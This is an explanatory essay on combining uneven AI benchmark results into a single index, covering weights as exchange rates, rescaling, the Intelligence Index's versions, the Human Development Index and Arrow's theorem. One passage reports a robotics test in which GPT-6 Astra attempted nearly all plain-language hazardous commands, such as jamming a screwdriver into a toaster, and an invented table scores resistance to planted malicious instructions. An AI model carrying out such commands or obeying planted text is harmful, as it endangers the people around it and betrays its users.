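# Combining uneven changes in AI capability into a single measure of progress

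## What a single measure of AI progress has to combine

A single measure of AI progress is one number that represents how good an AI model is, or how quickly models are improving. People build such measures because a new model rarely improves at everything. It may write better code than its predecessor but cost more to run, or answer harder questions but invent more of the sources it cites. When some results improve and others get worse, the results alone don't show which model is better overall. Combining them into one number makes it possible to rank the models, but someone first has to decide how much each result counts.

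Many people want a single measure of AI progress. Buyers want to know which model to pay for, and forecasters need a series they can plot over time and extend. AI developers write safety policies that tie precautions to how capable a model has become, and governments that want to regulate only the most powerful models need a way to identify them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, offers its benchmark results to researchers, developers and decision-makers. These groups have different needs. For example, buyers can test a model on their own work before trusting a ranking, which forecasters can't do with models that don't exist yet.

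### Benchmarks, profiles and indices

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks might be fixing software bugs or solving mathematics problems, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. A model's *profile* is the list of its individual results. An *index* combines several benchmark scores or other measurements into one number.

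Anyone building an index must first choose a *basket* and *weights*. The basket is the set of benchmarks that the index includes at a given date. A component's weight is the share of the index that it contributes, and weighting all components equally is still a choice.

The *frontier* is the best result any model has achieved by a given date. On a fixed benchmark, it can't fall, even in a month when every new release is worse than the last one. Different models may hold the records in coding and robotics, so a set of frontier results can combine abilities that no single system has.

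### What a score belongs to

A model's reported test score, such as 63%, also depends on the software wrapper and effort setting used in the test. The wrapper, which researchers also call a scaffold or harness, is the program around the model. It supplies the task, carries out the model's commands and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. The effort setting controls how much computation the model may use before it answers.

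The same model can score very differently depending on the wrapper. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract, turn-based environments whose rules and goals the model has to discover by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard wrapper. Astra scored 99.9% in a wrapper that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so that it can reuse earlier work.

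Something similar happened with physical robots. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment by Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robotics models, in which Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164.34 of AI processing per attempt. Robocurve then let the model adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for a new AI response before each one. With these changes, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of 4 minutes and used $12.72 of AI processing per attempt. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but a thirteenfold fall in cost is hard to attribute to luck.

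This matters because testers don't all use the same wrapper for every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) draws partly on scores that Epoch AI collected from outside sources, which generally did not use the same wrapper for different models on the same benchmark. Part of the gap between two models' scores in such data may therefore come from differences between their wrappers.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) summarises experiments with longer thinking as showing "logarithmic gains at best". Each doubling of computation adds roughly the same number of points, so each further point takes more computation than the last. A score at the highest effort setting is therefore incomplete without the amount of computation used.

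### Success, resources and faults

A new release can change a model's success on tasks, the resources it uses, and its faults or dangers. Most benchmarks measure success. Resources are the money, time and computation that an attempt takes. Faults and dangers are problems beyond failing the task, such as inventing a source or carrying out a hazardous instruction. Faults are worth distinguishing from failures because a false citation may leave a user worse off than if she had never asked, while a failed bug fix leaves her about where she started, apart from the resources used.

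Success rates and resource use sometimes improve together. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra at 72.6% and roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reported these figures itself, and the times come from simulations, but Astra is better on both measures, so there is no trade-off between them. Other comparisons do involve a trade-off. Robocurve found that Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could control a robot well enough to put a block in a bowl covered by a piece of paper. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, this took seven minutes, while a specialised robotics model needed seven seconds. A scoring rule that records only success would give both models the same score.

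A single measure of progress has to count some improvements as both gains and dangers. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on another Robocurve test, in which researchers gave models controlling robotic arms plain-language instructions to do hazardous things, such as jamming a metal screwdriver into a toaster. Astra attempted 97 of 100 and completed the action 62% of the time. Robocurve's researchers attributed many of the failed attempts across the test to clumsiness or overheating hardware rather than to caution. Better motor control, which any robotics benchmark would count as a gain, would therefore also lead to more completed hazardous acts unless the model became more willing to refuse.

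These quantities have no common unit. Success is measured as a share of tasks, resources in dollars or minutes, and faults as a share of the occasions on which something could go wrong. Success and faults can both be written as percentages, but ten percentage points of coding tasks solved and ten of attacks resisted are shares of different things.

Converting every gain and loss to dollars would produce a single unit, but it requires assuming how much each one is worth, and to whom, which is the disputed question. A finished piece of code has a market price, and so does an hour spent checking a citation, though those prices depend on who is paying. An invented source costs a novelist almost nothing and a law firm a great deal. When an attacker hijacks a model, some of the damage may fall on people who never bought it.

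### More capable, more useful, better overall

Three phrases often used as synonyms have different meanings here. A model is *more capable* than another if it succeeds at more tasks under test conditions. It is *more useful* to a particular person if she benefits more from using it, after accounting for its price, the wait and the effort of checking its work. It is *better overall* if its gains outweigh its losses across everything that matters, including effects on other people.

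In robotics, a large gain in capability has not yet brought much practical use. Understanding Robots reports that on one of Robocurve's tasks, placing a block into a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. But Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is far too slow for most robotics tasks. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, said that Astra's abilities had shocked people, but also said, "Currently it's not very useful."

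The same gap exists in office work, though it is less visible. Epoch AI notes that most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a report. Its polling finds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A higher score on the narrow task may or may not carry over to the rest of the job. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion among its staff, one speaker suggests that benchmarks now explain less of what people might want to know about a system. Another replies that there is simply more for benchmarks to reveal when models are more capable. Both could be right, since benchmarks can reveal more about a system while the number of things people want to know about it grows even faster.

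"Better overall" is the hardest of the three to establish, except when one model *dominates* another, meaning it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Anyone who accepts the list of components can then rank the two models without weights. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how much of one component a person would give up for more of another.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a new one, and an evaluator tests both in the same wrapper. The models and figures are invented.

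| Measurement | Old model | New model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks completed | 60% | 80% | Better |
| Cited sources that exist and support the claim | 95% | 85% | Worse |
| Planted malicious instructions resisted | 90% | 80% | Worse |
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $3 | Worse |

The coding row measures success, the cost row measures resources, and the two rows between them measure faults and dangers. A planted malicious instruction is text that an attacker hides in a web page or file, hoping the model will obey it instead of its user.

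Neither model is better on every row, so whether the new one counts as progress depends on how the rows are weighted. Three of the four rows got worse, but counting rows weights them equally, and nobody has argued for that. A programmer who tests all her code automatically and never asks for a citation may think the new model well worth $3. A historian who wants references will see that unsupported ones rose from one in twenty to about one in seven. A company that lets the model read incoming email has reason to look at the third row first. A chart of the coding frontier could show only the 20-point jump. Each of these people has read the table correctly, but the table can't show whether any single number could serve them all.

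### A robotics benchmark with a surprising leader

Real profiles can be this uneven even when only success is measured. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a robotics benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks cover five dimensions: 12 test generalisation (coping with changed scenes and objects), 6 test memory, and 8 each test precision, long sequences of steps, and "open" instructions that the training data did not cover. The score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

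The overall score is an average of the five dimensions instead of the 42 tasks, so that the dimensions with more tasks do not dominate. That reason is sensible, but the method gives individual tasks unequal weight. Each dimension carries 20% of the total, so a single memory task counts for 3.3% and a single generalisation task for 1.7%.

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published results for 30 robot-control models. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first overall with 13.07 points out of 100, largely because of its scores on memory and long sequences. Spatial Forcing came second with 12.38 and led on generalisation, while X-VLA led on precision and finished fourth. The top scores were close together and far below the 80.42 scored by human experts who operated the simulated robot. If all 42 tasks were averaged equally, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA would still beat Spatial Forcing, but by about 0.05 points instead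 of 0.69.

Then Astra, a general-purpose model competing with specialised ones, briefly took first place. Understanding Robots examined where the points came from. Astra did very well on tasks that needed "book smarts", such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and poorly on tasks that needed precise movement, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The strongest specialised models had the opposite profile. Enough of the 42 tasks rewarded reasoning for Astra to finish with the highest average, but by this account, just a couple more tasks that needed precise movement might have put another model first.

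That last claim is an informed guess, and no one appears to have recomputed the ranking to check it. The effect would also depend on where the extra tasks went. Two more precision tasks would split the 20% weight that precision already has, whereas a new dimension, such as handling fragile objects, would reduce the weight of all the others. Either way, the leader depended on the choice of tasks and their weights as well as on the models. RoboDojo's maintainers have since split the simulation leaderboard, so agent-based systems like Astra no longer share a ranking with specialised robot models.

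A high average can also hide a complete failure on one task. In a later benchmark by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the September model, led with a mean of 71.0, 13.5 points ahead of the runner-up, and excelled at the toy piano. Laurente-Ticong adds that none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

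Robotics may make AI models look more uneven than they are in general. Understanding Robots argues that the big developers of language models all optimise for much the same thing, coding and agentic tasks (those in which the model acts through software over many steps), so their models' benchmark scores rise and fall together. Robotics companies, by contrast, often tune their machines for particular jobs. Epoch AI likewise finds that scores correlate highly even across nominally different domains, which allows it to combine them into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It leaves open whether the correlation comes from some general ability or from companies working hard on every domain at once. But these scores measure success at tasks, so their correlation is no evidence about a model's price, how often it invents sources or how well it resists attack, the three rows that got worse in the invented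 example.

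## Weighted averages and the exchange rates they imply

The usual way to turn a profile into one number is a weighted average. To build one from the invented example above, someone chooses which rows to include, puts them on a common scale and gives each row a weight. The index is the sum of the weighted scores.

Three of the four rows are already percentages where higher is better, so only cost needs converting. Suppose she gives 100 points to a model that costs nothing and 0 points to one that costs $10 per attempt. The old model, at $1, gets 90 points and the new one, at $3, gets 70.

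| Component | Weight | Old model | New model | Change in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks completed | 40% | 60 | 80 | +8 |
| Sound citations | 20% | 95 | 85 | −2 |
| Malicious instructions resisted | 20% | 90 | 80 | −2 |
| Cost | 20% | 90 | 70 | −4 |
| Index | 100% | 79 | 79 | 0 |

With these weights the models tie. The eight index points gained on coding pay exactly for the eight lost on the other rows.

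The index is I = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the model's score on component i, wᵢ is that component's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

### Weights as prices

If a model gains one point on component j, the index rises by wⱼ. A loss of wⱼ/wₖ points on component k cancels that rise. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two components. In the example it is 40/20, so one extra point on coding makes up for two points lost on citations.

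The exchange rate is the same at every point on the scale. A fall from 95% to 85% in sound citations lowers the index by 2 points, and so does a fall from 15% to 5%, though the second would leave almost no citations a reader could trust. A weighted average also sets no minimum score for any capability. A model that resisted no malicious instructions would lose 18 index points relative to the old model, but a perfect coding score would offset 16 of them.

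People who rank countries and universities faced this problem long before anyone ranked AI models. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that weights in an average like this one act as trade-offs between components, although people tend to read them as statements of importance. Someone choosing weights might readily agree that security deserves 20% of an index and coding 40%, but hesitate if asked whether five more coding tasks solved per hundred are worth ten more successful attacks per hundred, which is the same choice.

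Artificial Analysis, the evaluator behind the humanoid robot test above, publishes an Intelligence Index of language models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that both Anthropic and Google cite it. One of the index's tests, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and has two components, accuracy and one minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. In version 4.1 of the index, accuracy had a weight of 8% and the hallucination component 4%. This is an exchange rate of two to one, since one point of accuracy counted as much as two points of the hallucination component.

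In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, and that its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. The first change adds 0.56 points to the index and the second subtracts 0.56, so the test contributes the same amount to both models' totals.

### Stated and effective weights

A component can affect a ranking only if models score differently on it. On a *saturated* benchmark, all the leading models score close to the maximum, so the benchmark may not change their ranking even if it has a large weight.

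Tests with the same weight can contribute very different amounts to a model's lead, even when they are far from saturated. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, two tests had a weight of 10% each: Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line, and GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 39.9%. That 19.2-point gap adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead on the index. On GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored for the previous version of the index, Astra got 33.2% and Sol 28.2%, which adds only 0.5 points. Astra's total was 6 points higher than Sol's, so Terminal-Bench supplied about a third of its lead and GDP.pdf about a twelfth.

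If we instead compare Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the two tests matter about equally, because Astra led by 7.1 points on one and 7.0 on the other. A component's effective weight therefore depends on which models are compared, even though its stated weight stays the same.

For a whole group of models, a standard measure of effective weight is the component's share of the variation in the index:

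share of component j = wⱼ × Cov(sⱼ, I) / Var(I)

Var(I) is the variance of the index across the models, and Cov(sⱼ, I) is the covariance of the component with the index, which is high when models that do well on one also do well on the other. Suppose an index has two components, each with a weight of 50%, and their scores have standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 2 and 10 points. If the two are uncorrelated, the first component accounts for about 4% of the variation in the index. Even if they are perfectly correlated, it accounts for only 17%.

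### How rescaling changes the rate

The index builder in the invented example gave 0 points to a cost of $10, so one dollar is worth 10 cost points, or 2 index points, the same as 5 percentage points of coding. Suppose she chose $10 because the most expensive model on the market cost that much. If the developer withdraws that model and the next most expensive costs $5, she might move the zero to $5. The old model's cost score then drops from 90 to 80 and the new model's from 70 to 40. Although the two models and the weights are unchanged, one dollar is now worth 10 percentage points of coding, and the tie at 79 becomes 77 for the old model and 73 for the new one.

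Minimum–maximum scaling places each value on a scale from the worst value to the best. When these limits come from the models being compared, one very bad or very expensive model can change the exchange rate for all of them.

The main alternative is to express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. In the two-test example, this gives both tests the same spread and so the same influence on the ranking. But one point on the first test then counts as much as five points on the second. If the first test is saturated, its small differences may come from chance or a few badly worded questions, and the rescaling magnifies them. When the spreads of two tests differ, an index can't both count a point equally on each test and give the tests equal influence.

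Ratings from head-to-head comparisons add another unit to convert. A model's *Elo rating*, a measure borrowed from chess, rises when the model beats an opponent, and rises more when the opponent is strong. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges to compare models' work on AA-Briefcase, a test built from multi-week business projects, and rates the models from the results. To include a rating in the index, it subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, which makes 20 Elo points worth one point on a 100-point scale. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index, the same as a gain of 7.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

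If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 Elo would be worth 15 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, and the published weight would still be 15%. The conversion also ignores changes below 500 or above 2,500 Elo. Artificial Analysis publishes the formula, but the table of weights doesn't show the exchange rate, and Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change the conversion as models improve.

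Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, argues in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that averaging raw scores mixes difficulty, scale and spread into "a single number that means little". His method compares models in pairs on each benchmark and counts only which one scored higher. This avoids the problem of incompatible scales but discards the margin in each comparison. A win by a fifth of a point on one benchmark counts as much as a win by twenty points on another, unless the benchmarks' weights compensate for the difference.

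### The Intelligence Index, version by version

Artificial Analysis changed its weights several times in 2026. The table lists the weights for version 4.1 (June), version 4.3 (September) and version 5 (October). Version 5 is still current, with a small correction to grading in November. The last column converts the version 5 weights into exchange rates, meaning the gain on each component that raises the index by one point.

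| Component | What it tests | v4.1 | v4.3 | v5 | Gain worth one index point in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects | – | 15% | 15% | 133 Elo |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Conversational agents in banking | 14% | – | – | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | – | 5% | 5% | 20 points |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | – | 10% | 5% | 20 points |
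| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | 10% | – | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | – | – | 15% | 6.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert science questions | 6% | – | – | – |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
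| Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line scientific research | – | – | 15% | 6.7 points |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Declining instead of answering wrongly | 4% | 5% | 5% | 20 points |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 6% | 5% | – | – |

Some rows also don't show that the test changed. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.1 to the harder 4.0 in September. In October, a 1,000-question edition called HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam, and a hard subset of a revised CritPt replaced the earlier CritPt.

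Artificial Analysis groups the components into four categories. Version 4.1 weighted agents at 34%, coding at 24%, scientific reasoning at 24% and general at 18%. Version 4.3 weighted agents at 30%, coding at 20%, scientific reasoning at 20% and general at 30%. Version 5 renamed agents "knowledge work" and weighted each category at 25%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) described the new weights in version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work. It also dropped IFBench, which tests instruction following, because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models. Version 4.2, an interim update in early September, removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It also doubled the weight on private test sets to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. That weight rose to 45% in version 4.3 and, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, to 60% in version 5.

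These are good reasons to prefer one test to another. A score on a secret test is better evidence of ability than a score on a public one whose answers a model may have seen in training, and a saturated test is little help in telling which of two leading models is stronger. But these reasons mostly concern the quality of the evidence. They don't justify a particular exchange rate between physics and academic knowledge, and changing the weights changes that rate too. In June, one point on Humanity's Last Exam made up for two points on CritPt, but by September it made up for only one. CritPt's relative weight had doubled, though physics had not become twice as valuable. Some of the increase may reflect a wish for tests that developers can't game, since CritPt's solutions are private.

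The weights do affect the ranking, because no model is best at everything. ITHome reports that when version 5 came out with nine tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led on FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, led on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The total does not include cost or speed. Artificial Analysis divides the money, time and output that a model needs to run the whole index by the number of tasks, and publishes the three averages beside the score. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4* page lists the small French model's score of 4 with a cost of about 4 cents and a time of 1.7 minutes per task. Leaving cost out lets buyers decide for themselves what a point is worth, but it also means that making a model cheaper to run cannot raise its score. In version 4.3, Astra and Fable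 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

Artificial Analysis also leaves visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English out of the total and tests them separately. In December 2026 it launched a separate Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

Anyone can check the arithmetic. Raschka (2026), in a gallery that compares the designs of language models, calculates category scores from the component results that Artificial Analysis publishes. For Mistral Large 4 he gets 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Version 5 weights the categories equally, so the total should be

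(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) / 4 = 26.05

and the published total is 26.0. Raschka warns that the match won't always be this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, while the rating on the model's page can change later.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known argument about hidden exchange rates concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme uses to compare countries. The index combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person. Until 2010 it was a plain average of three rescaled scores. Since then it has been their *geometric mean*, the cube root of their product, which makes a very low score on one component harder to offset with high scores on the others.

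In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that the HDI's new formula greatly reduced the weight on a longer life in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country's HDI could rise with a little economic growth even while its life expectancy was falling.

The exchange rate follows from the formula. The life expectancy score starts from zero at 20 years, and the income score is logarithmic and starts from zero at $100 a year. If L is life expectancy and y is income per person, one extra year of life raises the HDI as much as this much extra income:

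y × ln(y/100) / (L − 20)

In the Human Development Index (HDI), an extra year of life expectancy is worth about $58 of income per person in a country with an income of $1,000 per person and a life expectancy of 60. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, it is worth about $5,200. That is about ninety times as much, although each component of the index has a weight of one third in both countries.

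When one country gains income and another gains years of life, the HDI's exchange rate between the two helps decide which country moves up the ranking, even if the index was never meant to put a price on life. A dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which is a fair reason to count income logarithmically. Ravallion asked for the trade-offs to be made explicit so that people could argue about them.

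The Intelligence Index does better than the HDI in this respect. Because it is a plain average, its exchange rates are constant within the limits of the scale, and a reader can work them out from the published weights and the Elo formula. A geometric mean of Mistral Large 4's four category scores would be 23.7 instead of 26.05, and one point on science, the model's weakest category, would be worth about three points on knowledge work, its strongest. A geometric mean would favour models without serious weaknesses, but the exchange rate would differ for every model.

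### Are equal weights neutral?

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index weights its four categories at 25% each. The OECD and Joint Research Centre handbook warns that equal weights, though they may look neutral, are a judgement that all components are worth the same, and that they can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing weights. Equal weights also depend on how the index builder has grouped the components.

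If Artificial Analysis split coding into two categories, one for software engineering and one for command-line work, and weighted all five categories equally at 20%, coding would rise from 25% to 40% of the index. Its weight relative to science would double. Assuming that both halves of a split category scored the same as the whole, splitting science instead would lower Mistral Large 4's total from 26.05 to 23.4, and splitting knowledge work instead would raise it to 29.0, without any change in the model.

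The four equal quarters of version 5 also depend on how tests are assigned to categories. In September, Artificial Analysis counted Humanity's Last Exam as scientific reasoning and GDP.pdf as general. In October, it put HLE-Diamond under general and GDP.pdf under knowledge work. If both tests had stayed in their September categories, the weights of version 5 would be 20% for agents, 25% for coding, 35% for science and 20% for general. The category weights would then be unequal, even though every model's score would be the same.

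Some index builders calculate the weights from the benchmark data. Hudson multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1 for each benchmark: how widely the ten best recent models are spread on it, what share of recent models have a score, and how new those models are. A benchmark with 0.9 for spread, 0.2 for coverage and 0.3 for recency separates the best models very well but gets a weight of only 0.054. Saturated tests fade out of the index without anyone having to remove them. However, the formula doesn't measure whether a test matters. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised compliance test could be highly relevant to a bank and still get little weight because few developers report results on it.

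Another approach is to weight skills by how much people use them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes six further indices from Artificial Analysis, for fields such as law, medicine and finance. These start from an official American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation and weight skills by how often they come up in the industry, which at least ties the weights to real work. Below the top few places, the order of the models changed considerably from one field to another. Frequency is still an imperfect guide to value. A hospital might use a model for paperwork every day and need it to spot a dangerous drug interaction only once a year, but spotting the interaction could easily matter more.

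## When a change of weights reverses the verdict

Some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. Suppose a new model dominates an old one. The difference between their index scores is

I(new) − I(old) = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the new model's score on component i minus the old model's. Under dominance no dᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. If every weight is positive, the sum must be positive too, so every such index puts the new model ahead.

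If neither model dominates and they aren't tied on every component, each is better on at least one, so each comes out ahead under some set of positive weights. Giving 99% of the weight to a component where the new model is better, or a higher share if needed, puts the new model ahead, because the weight on its losses elsewhere can be made as small as we like. The same is true of the old model. Those weights may be absurd, so the practical question is how far defensible weights have to move before the verdict changes.

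*LivingArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models question one another, scores each model separately on its questions and its answers. GPT-5.5 came first on both, so it led at every weighting. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked second when only answers counted, but fell to fifth when questions got a quarter of the weight.

### Three percentages, several verdicts

Leave cost out of the invented example for a moment. Coding rose from 60% to 80%, sound citations fell from 95% to 85%, and resistance to malicious instructions fell from 90% to 80%. If coding has weight a and the other two share the rest equally, the change in the index is

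20a − 10(1 − a)/2 − 10(1 − a)/2 = 30a − 10

The new model counts as progress only if coding has more than a third of the weight. Since the other two scores both fell by 10 points, it doesn't matter how we divide the remaining weight between them. The table also includes two rules that aren't weighted averages.

| Rule | Old model | New model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 20%, the others 40% each | 86 | 82 | Worse by 4 |
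| Equal weights | 81.67 | 81.67 | No change |
| Coding 50%, the others 25% each | 76.25 | 81.25 | Better by 5 |
| Geometric mean of success rates | 80.1 | 81.6 | Better |
| Geometric mean of failure rates (lower is better) | 12.6 | 18.2 | Worse |

The last two rows use the same data and the same equal weights but give opposite verdicts, because a geometric mean depends on ratios, and these differ between successes and failures. Measured by successes, coding rose by a third while the other two scores each fell by about a tenth, so the gain is larger than the losses combined. Measured by failures, the new model fails half as many coding tasks, but its bad citations triple and successful attacks on it double, which together outweigh the gain in coding. With an ordinary average, it makes no difference whether successes or failures are measured, because the average failure rate is just 100 minus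 the average success rate.

Which version is better depends on where the value and the harm come from. Someone who earns money from each finished piece of code has reason to count successes. But if a company suffers a loss every time an attack gets through, a fall in resistance from 90% to 80% roughly doubles its losses, though the fall sounds much milder. A geometric mean of failure rates can also give odd results, since a fall in one rate from 0.2% to 0.1% would fully offset a rise in another from 40% to 80%.

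A harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low scores. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark of small models that handle images and text, uses one to combine seven scores with equal nominal weights. Each score's effective weight is then inversely proportional to its square. Two of the seven scores accounted for 55% of the effective weight, averaged over 42 models.

In the invented example, the harmonic mean of successes rises from 78.3 to 81.6. The lowest score in either profile was the old model's 60% for coding, so improving that score raises the mean most. Someone who chooses this rule because she worries about weak spots such as poor security might find that it ranks the less secure model higher.

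### Benchmarks as voters

A different approach is to ignore the size of the scores and let each benchmark vote for the model that does better on it. In the invented example the old model wins by two rows to one. With three or more models, voting can fail to produce a ranking at all. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks, where each task ranks the models from best to worst:

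| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

In the middle column, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five. Whichever model we rank first, another model beats it on a majority of the tasks.

Many benchmarks avoid these cycles by counting each model's wins over every other model on every task. A and B then tie with 10 wins each, ahead of C with 7. If a model D is added, and B beats it on all nine tasks but A beats it on only six, B leads A by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A and B hasn't changed on any task.

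In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task places one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
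- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and other models on the list make no difference.
- No single task settles the order of every pair of models regardless of the rest.

Few people would give up the second condition, since a ranking could then place a model above one that dominates it. Giving up the fourth means relying on one benchmark. The remaining options are to give up the first or the third. Counting wins gives up the third, while majority voting keeps the third but sometimes produces no ranking.

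How much this matters in practice depends on how often real measurements rank models in a cycle, where each model beats the next on most measurements and the last beats the first. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such cycles in results from HELM, an evaluation suite that records several measurements for each model. They used results on exam questions in 57 subjects and treated measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

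But they were searching for cycles, and they counted a subject if even one combination of models and measurements produced one. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measurements, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. Majority voting works when the measurements disagree in an orderly way. For example, it always produces a ranking if the number of measurements is odd and we can line the models up so that each measurement's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side. Arrow's first condition is then stronger than necessary.

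Dropping the third condition can also change a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high school world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third. They then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's rank for time but not GPT-3.5's. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth overall, behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

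### Using the size of the scores

Arrow's theorem covers only methods that ignore the size of the scores, so it doesn't apply to a weighted average. On fixed scales, a weighted average meets the third condition because D's scores don't appear in the totals for A and B. If the scales depend on which models are included, other models can affect the comparison again, as happened when withdrawing an expensive model broke the tie between the two invented ones.

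Someone then has to decide how a point on one benchmark compares with a point on another. Rankings discard the margins, as Hudson's pairwise comparisons do, but *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that the margins may not mean much when scales and difficulty vary between tests. Zhang and Hardt add that even two tests with similar scales may not be comparable. If points are easier to gain on one of them, an average gives more credit for progress there. So we can keep the third condition if we set exchange rates between benchmarks, but that means arguing about weights again.

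Zhang and Hardt also measured how far changes in weights can move real rankings. They took seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random labels. This shrinks every gap between models on that task by the same proportion. The models stay in the same order on the task, but it counts for less in the average, as if its weight had been cut. They then searched for the set of cuts that moved the overall ranking furthest.

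Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more also tended to have less stable rankings. On a scale of disagreement from 0 (every task gives the same ranking) to 1 (the rankings look random), SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, scored 0.13, and the worst cuts reversed the order of 12% of all pairs of models. An early version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, scored 0.82, and the worst cuts reversed 54%. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96. It was weaker, at 0.61, for eleven benchmarks that count wins, where instability was tested by adding weaker models.

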